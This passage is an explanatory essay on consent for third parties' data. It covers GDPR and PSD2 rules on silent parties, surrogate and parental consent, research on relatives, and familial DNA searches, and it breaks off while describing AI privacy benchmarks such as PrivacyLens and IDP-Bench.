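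HappyPayments has delegated access to Ana's account, much as a personal agent has access to her email. The main difference is that everyone knows in advance what HappyPayments is for.

### Why Ana's agreement isn't her friend's consent

PSD2 requires the customer's "explicit consent", but the EDPB decided that this phrase means something different there than in the GDPR. Under PSD2, Ana's explicit consent is part of making the contract and isn't a legal basis for processing anyone's data. HappyPayments processes Ana's own data mainly under the GDPR's legal basis for processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject.

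That basis doesn't cover Ana's friend Lena, who sometimes receives money from her, because Lena has no contract with HappyPayments. The EDPB calls someone in Lena's position a silent party. The European Parliament asked about silent parties in 2018. One of its questions, according to Iles in *The EDPB Replies to Queries from European Parliament*, was whether a service can legitimately process their data when only the user has given explicit consent. Out-Law reports that the EDPB replied that a service might not need the silent parties' consent, because it could have a legitimate interest in performing its contract with the user.

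Under the 2020 guidelines, which develop this answer, HappyPayments still has to pass the three-step legitimate interests test. Its interest is in giving Ana the service she asked for, and Lena's reasonable expectations limit what processing counts as necessary. People who receive a bank transfer know it will appear on the sender's statement, and they can probably expect the sender to use some tool to read her statements, but they have no reason to expect the company behind the tool to take an interest in them.

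The EDPB therefore rules out almost any other use of silent parties' data. HappyPayments could not send Lena advertisements, for example. The GDPR sometimes allows a company to reuse data for a purpose compatible with the original one, but the EDPB says that rule does not apply here because the service has no relationship with silent parties, needs their data only for its contract with someone else, and handles financial information. The only exception is for uses that EU or national law provides for, such as checks against money laundering.

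HappyPayments can't avoid this problem by asking Lena for permission. According to Out-Law, the EDPB said in a 2018 letter that services could not use silent parties' data for other purposes without consent, which seemed to leave consent as an option. In 2020 the EDPB called such consent "legally not feasible", because a service would have to process the silent party's data in order to ask for it. The Belgian authority had used the same argument against Twoo's invitations. The argument is strong when HappyPayments would have to search Ana's records for Lena's details, but weaker if Lena later installs the app herself, since HappyPayments could then ask her directly without using anything from Ana's account.

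### A transfer for physiotherapy

Suppose Lena has had an operation and is short of money. Ana sends her €90 with the description "physio after your operation". At the end of the month, Ana opens HappyPayments to see what she has spent.

The app needs the amount and the date, and probably Lena's name so that Ana can recognise the payment. In the EDPB's example, a HappyPayments customer wants an overview of two months' spending and ticks boxes for the amount, the date and the payee's name. HappyPayments requests only those fields from the banks. It leaves out the payee's account number and the description because the customer didn't ask for them.

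With these settings, HappyPayments learns that Ana sent Lena €90. It may show Ana the payment, include it in her monthly total and perhaps file it under gifts. It may not search other customers' accounts for Lena to find out how often her friends help her with money, and then sell that information to a lender. It must delete the record when it no longer needs it for Ana's service, unless a law requires it to keep the record longer.

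If HappyPayments does collect the description, it has information about Lena's health. The GDPR prohibits processing health data and other "special categories", such as religious beliefs and trade union membership, unless an exception applies. The exceptions do not include legitimate interests or necessity for a contract. The EDPB thinks payment services could rely only on the explicit consent of the person concerned or on a specific law that serves a substantial public interest. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies whether the information concerns a user "or any other natural person" (quoted in draft guidelines by European Commission and EDPB, 2025).

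So four words in the description make a transfer unlawful to process in full, even though it looks unremarkable under the legitimate interests test. Ana's explicit consent could cover a payment to her own psychiatrist, since the health information would be about her, but it can't cover Lena's operation. If no exception applies, the EDPB suggests technical measures to keep such data out, and a simple one is not to request the description field.

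Leaving out the description won't always be enough. If Ana's husband pays his psychiatrist from the joint account, the payee's name may reveal that he is having treatment. As a co-holder, he accepts that Ana can see the payment. But if he doesn't use HappyPayments, he is also a silent party under the EDPB's definition, and the company would need an exception for his health data. His explicit consent would be fairly easy to get, because Ana can ask him to give it to HappyPayments himself before she connects the account. The EDPB also warns that a series of ordinary payments can reveal something sensitive that no single payment does. Leaving out fields can't entirely prevent this.

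### Too permissive and too strict

The rule's weakness for Lena is that she doesn't know HappyPayments exists. In arguing for limits on further use, the EDPB acknowledges that silent parties may not be aware of who is processing their data. Lena could object to processing based on legitimate interests, but only if she knew about it. Her reasonable expectations don't protect her very securely either, because if everyone comes to use apps like HappyPayments, a company can argue that people now expect their friends' apps to process their data.

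The EDPB repeats the GDPR's duty to inform people whose data came from somebody else, but doesn't explain how HappyPayments should reach a person it knows only as a name on a transfer. When the guidelines were still a draft, EFA, a fintech industry group, asked in its *Comments regarding Guidelines 06/2020* (2020) for clearer requirements for informing silent parties. The GDPR excuses a company from notifying people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, so silent parties may get no more than a privacy notice on the website of a company they have never heard of.

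Writing to every silent party would have its own drawbacks. HappyPayments would have to find Lena's email address, which it doesn't otherwise need, and its message would tell her that Ana uses a budgeting app. Banks would do better to tell all their customers that the people they pay may use such services. Lena still wouldn't know which company had her data, but she would at least know to be careful about what she and her friends write in the description field.

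Industry groups objected that the draft was too strict. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, asked for a more pragmatic approach. The European Banking Federation wanted no new technical requirements, and feared that the proposed measures to minimise data would conflict with PSD2's technical standards and could put banks in breach of the law. Those standards generally require a bank to give a service the same account information that the customer can see herself, so a bank that removes fields on its own initiative risks withholding information it has to provide.

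Filtering out the whole description field is fairly simple if the bank's system lets the app request fields separately. Filtering out only the medical descriptions is much harder, because the software would have to recognise illnesses, treatments and abbreviations in many languages. If HappyPayments ran the filter, it would also have to read the medical descriptions in order to remove them. Either method would take away information that customers use, such as the description Ana wrote to remember what her payment was for.

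In its final guidelines, the EDPB makes some allowance for these difficulties by recommending digital tools for selecting data and saying that services "may explore" ways to exclude special categories. But if a service has no exception for health data, the prohibition on processing it still applies, even if filtering it out is expensive.

### Taking other people's data to a new company

A customer can also move her records under the GDPR's right to data portability. Article 20 lets her obtain personal data she has provided to a company, and have it sent to another, if the first company processes it by computer on the basis of her consent or a contract with her. This data often concerns other people too. Bird & Bird's *Data portability guidance* points out that emails relate to both the sender and the recipient, and bank details to the payer and the payee.

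Under Article 20(4), the right to data portability must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The Article 29 Working Party interpreted this as still letting a person move files that mention someone else, since otherwise she could hardly move her email or bank history at all. According to Lexgo, the new company may process the other people's data only if it has an appropriate legal ground of its own. The National Law Review adds that the company cannot use their information for its own purposes. The Working Party's guidance, which the Belgian authority cited in the Twoo case, leads to much the same result as the silent-party rule. Ana can take her payment history to a new service, but the service can't use Lena's name in it for its own purposes.

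The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, goes further. Article 6(9) requires these platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, to give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. A user can authorise another company to receive the data for her, presumably including the company behind her personal agent. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission and the EDPB published in October 2025, the duty explicitly extends to other people's personal data in the user's files, which can include messages and photographs. Because the gatekeeper is legally obliged to hand these over, it doesn't need the other people's consent.

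The draft gives the other people some protection. A gatekeeper should offer tools for leaving their data out of the transfer, and warn the requester that they are responsible for any such data they ask for. If the gatekeeper has already identified the other people, it should also give them a link to a dashboard that lists the companies that have received their data. Lena has nothing like this for Ana's bank account. The receiving company needs its own legal basis and must tell the other people what it is doing, unless the household exemption applies.

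However, the gatekeeper may not ask what the receiving company wants the data for, or collect information on how it complies with the GDPR. The Commission and the EDPB reason that a company's compliance information doesn't necessarily predict its future behaviour, and that a gatekeeper doesn't need it to meet its own GDPR duties. The Data Transfer Initiative, a group that promotes portability, considers these limits too restrictive. Its paper *The DMA-GDPR joint guidelines* (2025) argues that gatekeepers should be able to refuse suspected criminals and to compare a company's privacy policy with the consent screen it shows users. That comparison could catch a dishonest company, but the consent screen is addressed to the user, so it would not show whether her friends had agreed.

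These guidelines may still change. The consultation drew more than 100 responses, and in March 2026 the Commission and the EDPB expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement*. The European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*, which discusses a July 2026 decision requiring Google to share search data with competitors, still describes them as a draft. That decision raises a similar problem, because Google must anonymise the people who typed the searches, but a search can also name someone else. The Act's duty to anonymise doesn't cover that person, whose data remain subject to the GDPR.

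PSD2's replacement is also close to adoption. On 29 October 2026, the Council adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive, and a parliamentary committee has since approved both. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). Most of the rules would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

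Under the new regulation, banks will have to offer customers a dashboard where they can see and withdraw the permissions they have given to outside services. The dashboard will help Ana remember that she once connected HappyPayments. Because it shows only a customer's own permissions, Lena can't use it to find out that HappyPayments has information about her.

### An agent without a fixed purpose

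In the EU, an agent that gathers Ana's bank transactions for her may count as an account information service, and PSD2 would then apply to it directly. No equivalent law covers her email and photographs, so the silent-party rule can only serve as a model there.

The model relies on a narrow purpose. Advertising to Lena clearly has nothing to do with showing Ana her spending, but it is harder to say what falls outside the purpose of an agent that helps Ana with whatever she asks. A provider might claim that everything it learns about her relatives could be useful to her one day. The EDPB, quoting the Working Party, warns companies against "identifying only one broad purpose" to justify processing that is only remotely related to it.

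One solution is to treat each task as a separate purpose. When Ana asks her agent to arrange her mother's party, it has good reason to search her messages for dietary requirements. It doesn't need to save anything it finds about her uncle's debts. The EDPB says that if a contract requires a service to pass personal data to another company, the service may pass on only what is necessary. The caterer would therefore get "no raw fish" rather than the cousin's whole message. This solution works less well for an agent's long-term memory, because users also want the agent to remember things for later. A provider could still ask Ana what she wants the agent to remember about other people, and delete the rest when a task is finished.

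Email also has no equivalent of the tick boxes for amount, date and payee. Most of a message is free text, like the description field, and an agent that skipped it couldn't find out who is allergic to nuts. The agent will inevitably read about illnesses, and the GDPR's prohibition on processing health data has no exception for legitimate interests. Taken strictly, the prohibition makes it hard for a provider to justify reading an ordinary family's mail on its own servers, and the only remedy in the payment rules is to keep the data out. If the software ran on Ana's own computer and sent nothing back to the provider, she could probably rely on the household exemption.

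The ban on further use is easier to apply to an agent, because nobody has to list the agent's tasks in advance. Whatever Ana asks for, she doesn't need the provider to advertise to her aunt or combine the data that several users' agents have collected about the same person. But the EDPB based its ban partly on articles of PSD2 that forbid services from using account data for anything the customer hasn't requested. Without a similar law for agents, a provider can still argue that the GDPR allows it to reuse the aunt's messages, for instance by claiming a legitimate interest in training its models on them.

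## Patients, children and relatives: when someone else may consent

Ana can't consent for her friend Lena when a payment app reads about Lena's physiotherapy. But if Lena were unconscious in hospital and had appointed Ana as her health-care agent, Ana could consent to surgery on her. That power comes from the role Lena gave her, not from low stakes, since surgery is much more serious than an app reading about physiotherapy.

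### Deciding for a patient

Hospitals depend on proxy consent. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care in the United States result from a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. For the rest, someone else has to decide, usually a relative.

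Someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't make them is called a surrogate. A patient can choose one while she is well. For patients who haven't, most American states rank the relatives whom doctors should turn to (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). The surrogate should follow any written instructions the patient left, known as an advance directive. If there are none, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient's wishes to do that should choose what is best for her. British legislation combines these standards instead of ranking them.

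A surrogate's consent therefore counts only if the patient is unable to decide or has appointed someone to decide for her. A competent adult can also appoint a representative, for instance by giving her son power of attorney over her bank account. Representatives have a duty to act for the person they represent, not for themselves. Their decisions must also meet a standard, so a doctor or a court can find that a decision was wrong.

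Ana meets none of these conditions with her aunt, who is competent and has appointed nobody. Ana's agent is trying to organise a good party for Ana, and nobody has told it to consider what would be best for her aunt. If Ana were her aunt's guardian, the agent might pass on a decision that Ana had made for her aunt. But Ana probably could not leave the decision itself to the agent, because a guardian must use her own judgement.

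### How often surrogates are right

Researchers can't ask a comatose patient what she wants, so they test substituted judgment on people who are still competent. They might ask a person whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped after a stroke had left her in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. They then separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those who were simply next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either.

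These choices were hypothetical, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse when the decision is real and they are frightened and grieving. Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement between 33% and 100%, with a median of 71%. It includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted them considerably better, so studies disagree about whether discussion helps. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that surrogates who have had such discussions are less likely to say that they don't know the answer, although they may be no more likely to get it right.

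Even a high accuracy rate can be misleading. In a stroke treatment study that shares the 2006 review's main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether 200 people would want a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 people wanted the drug, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five people who didn't want it.

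An agent that predicted whether Ana's guests would mind sharing their phone numbers could have the same weakness. Most guests wouldn't mind, so the agent could be right about nearly everybody and still be wrong about the guest who is hiding her number from a former partner. Consent matters most to people like her, and the agent's average accuracy across all guests is a poor measure of how well it protects them.

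The research also raises the question of why surrogates have authority at all. Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a crude rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it gives her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

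The rule predicted the patient's wishes as well as her family did, but it would be odd to say that it had consented for her. A surrogate's authority must therefore rest on something besides accuracy, such as the patient's trust in the surrogate or respect for the family. Surrogates seem to agree. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of predictive software. A major theme was that surrogates, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. This is hard to reconcile with substituted judgment, but it shows that the surrogates didn't think a more accurate predictor would have a better right to decide.

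### If an agent could forecast a friend's answer

Suppose Ana's agent has read ten years of her aunt's messages and can predict the aunt's answers far better than any surrogate could. If it correctly predicts that the aunt would let the invitation service have her number, has the aunt consented?

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two reasons for doubting that hypothetical consent has any moral force. The first is that consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it, just as water quenches thirst only if it is actually there. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add no justification of its own. If an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to go on living, her wish to live already seems to justify the transfusion.

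Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He imagines a different unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who is deeply committed to refusing transfusions. Both patients would benefit equally from the blood, and neither has said anything, yet giving it to one seems morally different from giving it to the other. The natural explanation is that they would have answered differently if asked.

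Enoch also answers the objection that the patient's reasons, rather than the fact that she would agree, justify the treatment. She might agree to a transfusion from fear of death, from duty to her family, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which. In each case she would agree, and this may be what makes the treatment permissible. He compares this to explaining something by a substance's solubility in water, which can be a good explanation even though different physical structures can make a substance soluble.

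Enoch's main conclusion depends on distinguishing two things people want when they want autonomy. One is nonalienation, his term for having a life that fits their deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the last say over certain matters. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at risk, but it is his dinner, and once he insists, the decision should be his. Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation, since a doctor who treats a patient as she would have wished respects her commitments. It can't help with sovereignty, because what she would have said doesn't give her the last say.

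This explains why a forecast can matter much more for a comatose patient than for Ana's aunt. The patient can't make a decision, so acting in line with her commitments may be the best the doctor can do. The aunt can answer a message this afternoon. If she is entitled to decide who gets her number, acting on a forecast takes that decision away from her, even if the forecast is correct. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. An agent could wrong him by acting on a prediction that he would say yes, even if the prediction was right.

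A defender of forecasting could fairly say that asking is sometimes pointless when the answer is already known. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch the case of a sleeping train passenger whom somebody gently touches at the last stop. She would surely agree, and it would be absurd to worry about her consent. But her likely agreement may simply be evidence that the touch is harmless and welcome. An agent can likewise use forecasts to judge whether a small disclosure needs anybody's permission. When permission is needed, asking does more than discover the answer. The aunt can say yes to the invitation but no to reminders, ask who runs the service, or change her mind next week.

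It is also unclear what should be forecast. Enoch discusses a weak-willed Christian Scientist who, if he were awake, would give in to temptation and ask for the transfusion. Enoch is unsure how much weight to give that predicted request. Similarly, Ana's aunt may care about her privacy but tap "Agree" whenever a box appears because she is busy. A model of her behaviour would predict the tap, but Ana could learn very little about what her aunt wants from that prediction.

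Predicting that someone would refuse is different, because nobody needs consent to leave a person alone. If the agent predicts that the cousin would object to the caterer knowing about her chemotherapy, that is a good reason not to tell him, even though the prediction isn't her own decision.

### Software that predicts what patients want

Bioethicists were debating such forecasts well before people could buy personal agents. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed software that would estimate a patient's wishes from large surveys of people similar to her in traits such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that this threatens her autonomy. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains the objection, her own values should guide her treatment, rather than correlations among people like her.

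In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, which could include her emails, medical records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. The proposal drew so much criticism that Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) wrote a long article in reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

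They cite a preliminary prototype that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, about as well as human surrogates or slightly better. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the proposal, helped to build it, using somewhat different methods. In another study, a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to the rate at which people repeat their own answers two weeks later. That study didn't concern medical decisions, so its figure may not apply in a hospital.

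Starke and Jox objected that a language model can't understand a patient's reasons and may fall back on whatever view was most common in its training data. Other critics doubted that social media posts express what people really value. Earp and colleagues reply that further training can make a model less likely to default to the majority view, and that people also present a polished version of themselves when they discuss future treatment with their families. They add that it can help to know whether Grandpa wants treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. This is convincing if the question is only what he wants. But knowing his reason would let his family tell whether it applied to an illness he had never considered, and a prediction alone wouldn't help them do that.

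The more important point for a personal agent is that even defenders of the software, such as Earp and colleagues, see it as a source of information for the people who decide. In most settings, they would combine it with human judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should treat her accordingly. Better software might answer the factual question, but it can't establish the moral claim, which applies to patients because they can no longer decide for themselves.

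Some suggestions would avoid the gap between prediction and consent by leaving the decision to the person herself. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style propose that the software fill in a draft advance directive while the person is still competent, so that she can correct and approve it. The directive then expresses her own decision, and the prediction only helps to draft it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* likewise favours digital tools that help people choose over tools that infer their choices. Ana's agent could draft the narrow permission it thinks her aunt would give and send it to her aunt for approval.

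Using someone's records in the personalised predictor also requires consent. Earp and colleagues want people to decide in advance which of their records it may use. If someone loses capacity first, they would consider asking a surrogate or using only public material, and they point out that the model can run locally without sending data to anyone. However, their own example shows that a patient's records can also contain information about other people. In it, the software explains a prediction by citing an email in which the patient, John, told Jack how sad he was that Jack's father couldn't communicate after a stroke. John's surrogate might authorise the use of John's emails, but she doesn't represent Jack's father.

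### Parents and children

Parents don't ordinarily need to be appointed, because the law makes them responsible for a child who can't yet decide for herself. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent, a child can give it from the age of sixteen, though member states may lower this to as little as thirteen. For a younger child, whoever holds parental responsibility must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that they have.

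A parent's power to consent has limits. Under Recital 38, parental consent should not be necessary for counselling services offered directly to a child, presumably because some children need help with problems at home. According to the EDPB's guidelines on consent, a child who reaches the relevant age can withdraw the consent her parents gave. Article 8 also covers only children who use a service. If Ana's agent uploads a picture of her eight-year-old niece, family law determines who represents the girl, normally her parents rather than her aunt.

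American courts have also allowed parents to consent for a child to something more contentious, the secret recording of the child's telephone calls. The leading case is the Sixth Circuit's *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998). Sandra Pollock had custody of her daughter Courtney after a bitter divorce in Kentucky. In May 1995, she recorded fourteen-year-old Courtney's calls with her father, Samuel, and his new wife, Laura. Nobody on the calls had agreed. Samuel and Laura sued under the federal wiretap law, which requires one participant's consent, and Sandra replied that she had consented "vicariously" for Courtney.

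The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that a parent can consent to a recording on a child's behalf if she has a "good faith, objectively reasonable basis" for believing that doing so is necessary and in the child's best interest. Sincere suspicions without reasonable grounds are not enough. The court warned that a parent couldn't record whatever calls she liked just by claiming to act in the child's interests.

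The court then refused to assume that Sandra had met the test. She said she feared Samuel was emotionally abusing Courtney. Laura and Courtney said Sandra had read in Courtney's diary that Samuel had hired a lawyer for the girl, and that Sandra wanted to listen to their confidential calls. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide what had motivated her. A parent in a custody fight has a lot to gain from such recordings, so it makes sense to examine whose interests the consent served.

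The decision is less convincing about Courtney's age. The test came from a Utah case, *Thompson v. Dulaney* (1993), about children of three and five who could not have consented themselves. Courtney was old enough to have her own lawyer and opinions about her calls. The Sixth Circuit declined to set an age limit because children mature at different rates, but that could equally have been a reason to ask how mature Courtney was. Without such an inquiry, a parent may override a teenager who understood the choice and would have refused.

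Other courts have set different rules. An Alabama court required a reasonable belief that the other parent was abusing, threatening or intimidating the child. South Carolina's Supreme Court adopted the federal test, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Michigan's Court of Appeals rejected the doctrine because it found nothing about parents in the federal statute, and the State Bar of Michigan tells lawyers that parents have no such right.

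Even where courts accept vicarious consent, Sandra could consent only for Courtney. Samuel and Laura, whose words were also on the tape, were competent adults, and no one suggested that Sandra could consent for them. She didn't need their consent under the federal one-party rule. Washington State requires consent from everyone on the call, and its Supreme Court rejected vicarious consent when prosecutors proposed it so that they could use a mother's testimony about her daughter's call. Even under the federal rule, a parent whose agent summarises a child's calls to update the family calendar would struggle to rely on *Pollock*, because summarising calls for convenience isn't necessary for the child's welfare.

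### The twin survey in Virginia

In the summer of 1998, a man opened an envelope from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), which was running a long-term study of twins that included his daughter. The questionnaire inside also asked her about her twin and her parents, including her father's health. He complained that the university had in effect made the whole family research subjects without their consent.

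The Office for Protection from Research Risks, which then oversaw federally funded research on people, investigated the university's ethics review board. Amber's *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* reports that in January 2000 the office and the Food and Drug Administration halted all research on people at VCU, citing administrative reasons. Many studies resumed by the end of the month, but the last restrictions remained until spring 2001, according to *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003). The suspension affected more than a thousand studies. It was a response to how the university ran its reviews, so it doesn't establish that researchers always need a relative's permission.

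But the regulators sided with the father on the underlying question. Under federal rules, a living person is a human subject if a researcher collects data about them by contacting them or obtains their identifiable private information. Someone can therefore be a subject without ever speaking to the researcher. The daughter could consent to answering the questionnaire, but if her answers made her father a subject, the review board had to consider his consent separately.

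Many researchers disagreed. Dale Hammerschmidt, who directed education in research ethics at the University of Minnesota, reported their objection that the answers were only "hearsay" about the father. Hearsay may be less reliable, but a false report that a man has had depression can hurt him at least as much as a true one. Hammerschmidt also raised a better objection, that a study of a boy with a rare disease may reveal which of his relatives carry the gene. If each of them becomes a subject, the researchers may need consent from all of them. Even studying medical records that include a family history could become difficult.

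Federal rules already let a review board waive consent in such cases if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would otherwise be impracticable. Hammerschmidt's university had treated these waivers as implied before the VCU case, but afterwards it always recorded them and the reasons for them. Recording a waiver is more honest than treating the daughter's agreement as her father's, because the board has to state that he didn't consent and explain why the study may go ahead anyway.

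Official advisers also tried to reassure researchers. NIH's *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), recommendations from the main American funder of medical research, addressed information that participants give about spouses, relatives, friends and acquaintances. It advised researchers to check whether they need each question about someone else, and to recruit that person as a subject if they have to verify the facts about her. The National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002) took the view that merely mentioning a third party doesn't necessarily make her a research subject. The committee's document was advice to the government, not official policy.

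Marianne Elliott, a research administrator who had worked for the federal regulator, thought the father was angry mainly because nobody had asked him. She said people often say yes, even to something awful, if you ask them first. If she was right, he was rather like the colleague with the book, and even an accurate prediction that he would have agreed to the survey would not have addressed his complaint.

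### What relatives' DNA reveals

The twin's father could at least have objected to particular questions, but genetic relatives can identify a person without saying anything about her. In 2018 Californian police arrested a suspect in the "Golden State Killer" murders after uploading DNA from a crime scene to a public genealogy website and finding distant cousins of his, none of whom had set out to identify him.

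*Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Yaniv Erlich and colleagues, 2018) studied how widely this method could work, using DNA data from 1.28 million customers of MyHeritage, a genealogy company where Erlich was chief science officer. For about 60% of people of European descent, a search found a third cousin or closer relative. The team estimated that a database covering 2% of a population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population.

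The team calculated that a DNA match with a third cousin typically left about 850 candidates for the person's identity. Knowing the person's sex, age to within five years and rough location could reduce these to 16 or 17, few enough to check one by one. The team also used a genealogy website to identify a woman who had given her DNA anonymously to a public research project.

This is an example of the dependence through similarity that Barocas and Levy describe. Individual consent gives little protection against it. Most people couldn't name all their third cousins, so if customers needed permission from every one, few people could have a DNA test. Erlich and colleagues proposed instead that testing companies add a cryptographic signature to each customer's data file and that genealogy websites accept only signed files. This would make it harder to upload DNA taken from a research project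 or someone's coffee cup, and it wouldn't depend on relatives' consent.

### Telling one's own story

The father in Virginia had a reasonable complaint, but his daughter would have had one too if he could have forbidden her to answer. Her experience of her parents' illnesses is part of her own life, just as the family messages are part of Ana's.

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2000) gives a legal version of this argument in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*. He argues that people's right to control information about themselves is a right to have the government stop others from speaking about them. He thinks the First Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids this when the speech is true. He also fears that once courts accept privacy as a reason to restrict true speech, they will accept other reasons. He makes an exception for people who have agreed, even implicitly, to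 keep a secret. A court can hold them to their word because they chose to restrict themselves.

A Massachusetts court reasoned similarly about a memoir in which Susanna Kaysen described years of chronic pain and its effect on her sexual relationship with her boyfriend, Joseph Bonome. She didn't name him, but his friends and family recognised him, and he sued for invasion of privacy. In *Bonome v. Kaysen* (2004), the judge dismissed his claim because Kaysen was telling her own story and he was inextricably part of it. The English Court of Appeal was less sympathetic to Loreena McKennitt's former friend, so countries differ on how far the freedom to tell one's own story extends.

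The argument is strong, but it supports a freedom to speak without consent. It doesn't mean that Kaysen could consent for Bonome by deciding to publish, and he plainly didn't agree. It also concerns only what a government may forbid, so Kaysen might have had a right to publish and still have wronged Bonome by not warning him.

It is less clear how much of this freedom extends to companies. Volokh applies his argument to businesses that pass on facts about their customers, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A provider might therefore claim that its stored page about Ana's aunt is also speech, and an American court might agree. But the provider couldn't rely on the most sympathetic part of the argument, Ana's interest in talking about her own life, because Ana isn't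 trying to tell anyone what is on the page.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to draft a toast for her mother's seventieth birthday. She can tell the guests about the winter when her father was out of work and the family lived on soup, and she doesn't need her sister's permission because her sister was there too. If the agent also finds the cousin's message and adds a line about how brave the cousin has been during chemotherapy, Ana should delete it, because the cousin told her in confidence and the whole family would hear it.

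## How AI assistants handle other people's information in tests

Ana can delete the line about her cousin's chemotherapy only if she reads the toast before anyone hears it. An agent that sends messages without showing them to her has to leave out the cousin's illness without her help. Researchers test for this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. So far, models have often shared more than they should in these tests. However, most of the tests cover the user's own secrets, and they rarely check whether anyone else consented.

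### Contextual integrity as a basis for tests

Most of these benchmarks rest on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, explain that whether a disclosure is acceptable also depends on the roles of the sender and the recipient. To turn this into a test, researchers describe each flow of information by five parameters:

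- the type of information;
- the subject, meaning the person it is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence".

The cousin wrote to Ana in confidence, sharing her own diagnosis and some foods to avoid. The cousin was both the subject of the information and its sender, and Ana was the recipient. If the agent forwards the message, the information and its subject stay the same, but the sender is now Ana's agent and the recipient is a caterer who hasn't promised to keep it confidential. The agent could make the flow acceptable by sending only the dietary restriction, "one guest can't eat raw fish".

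Consent is only one of many possible transmission principles. A test based on contextual integrity therefore mainly measures whether the sharing was permissible, and a model could pass it without anyone having consented.

PrivacyLens, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential early test of this kind. They wrote 493 short descriptions of sensitive flows using the five parameters, then expanded them into stories and then into records of an agent at work. This let them question a model about a situation and also see what it did when a user gave it a task. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers didn't reliably predict their behaviour, and that even GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B leaked sensitive information in more than 25% of interactions. Those models are old now, but the gap between models' answers and their behaviour is a reason to be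 careful with any test that consists only of questions.

### IDP-Bench

Hussain and colleagues designed such a test for interdependent privacy, which they describe as the first for language models. Some of the PrivacyLens descriptions involved several people but didn't distinguish between them. The researchers used an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, to rewrite the descriptions so that the data always concerned more than one person, as a group photo, contact list or meeting notes would. Each new description names a main subject and at least one other affected person, called a secondary subject, and explains why the data concern both, for example because they are relatives or were in the same place. Automated checks rejected any description that implied the secondary subjects had consented.

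The same model then turned the descriptions into seven-sentence stories. The first four sentences introduce the people, the next two describe the data, and the last states what sharing the data would expose about the secondary subjects. Because the last sentence would reveal the answer, the models being tested get a vague instruction in its place, like one a busy user might give. Hussain and colleagues discarded three incomplete stories, leaving 97.

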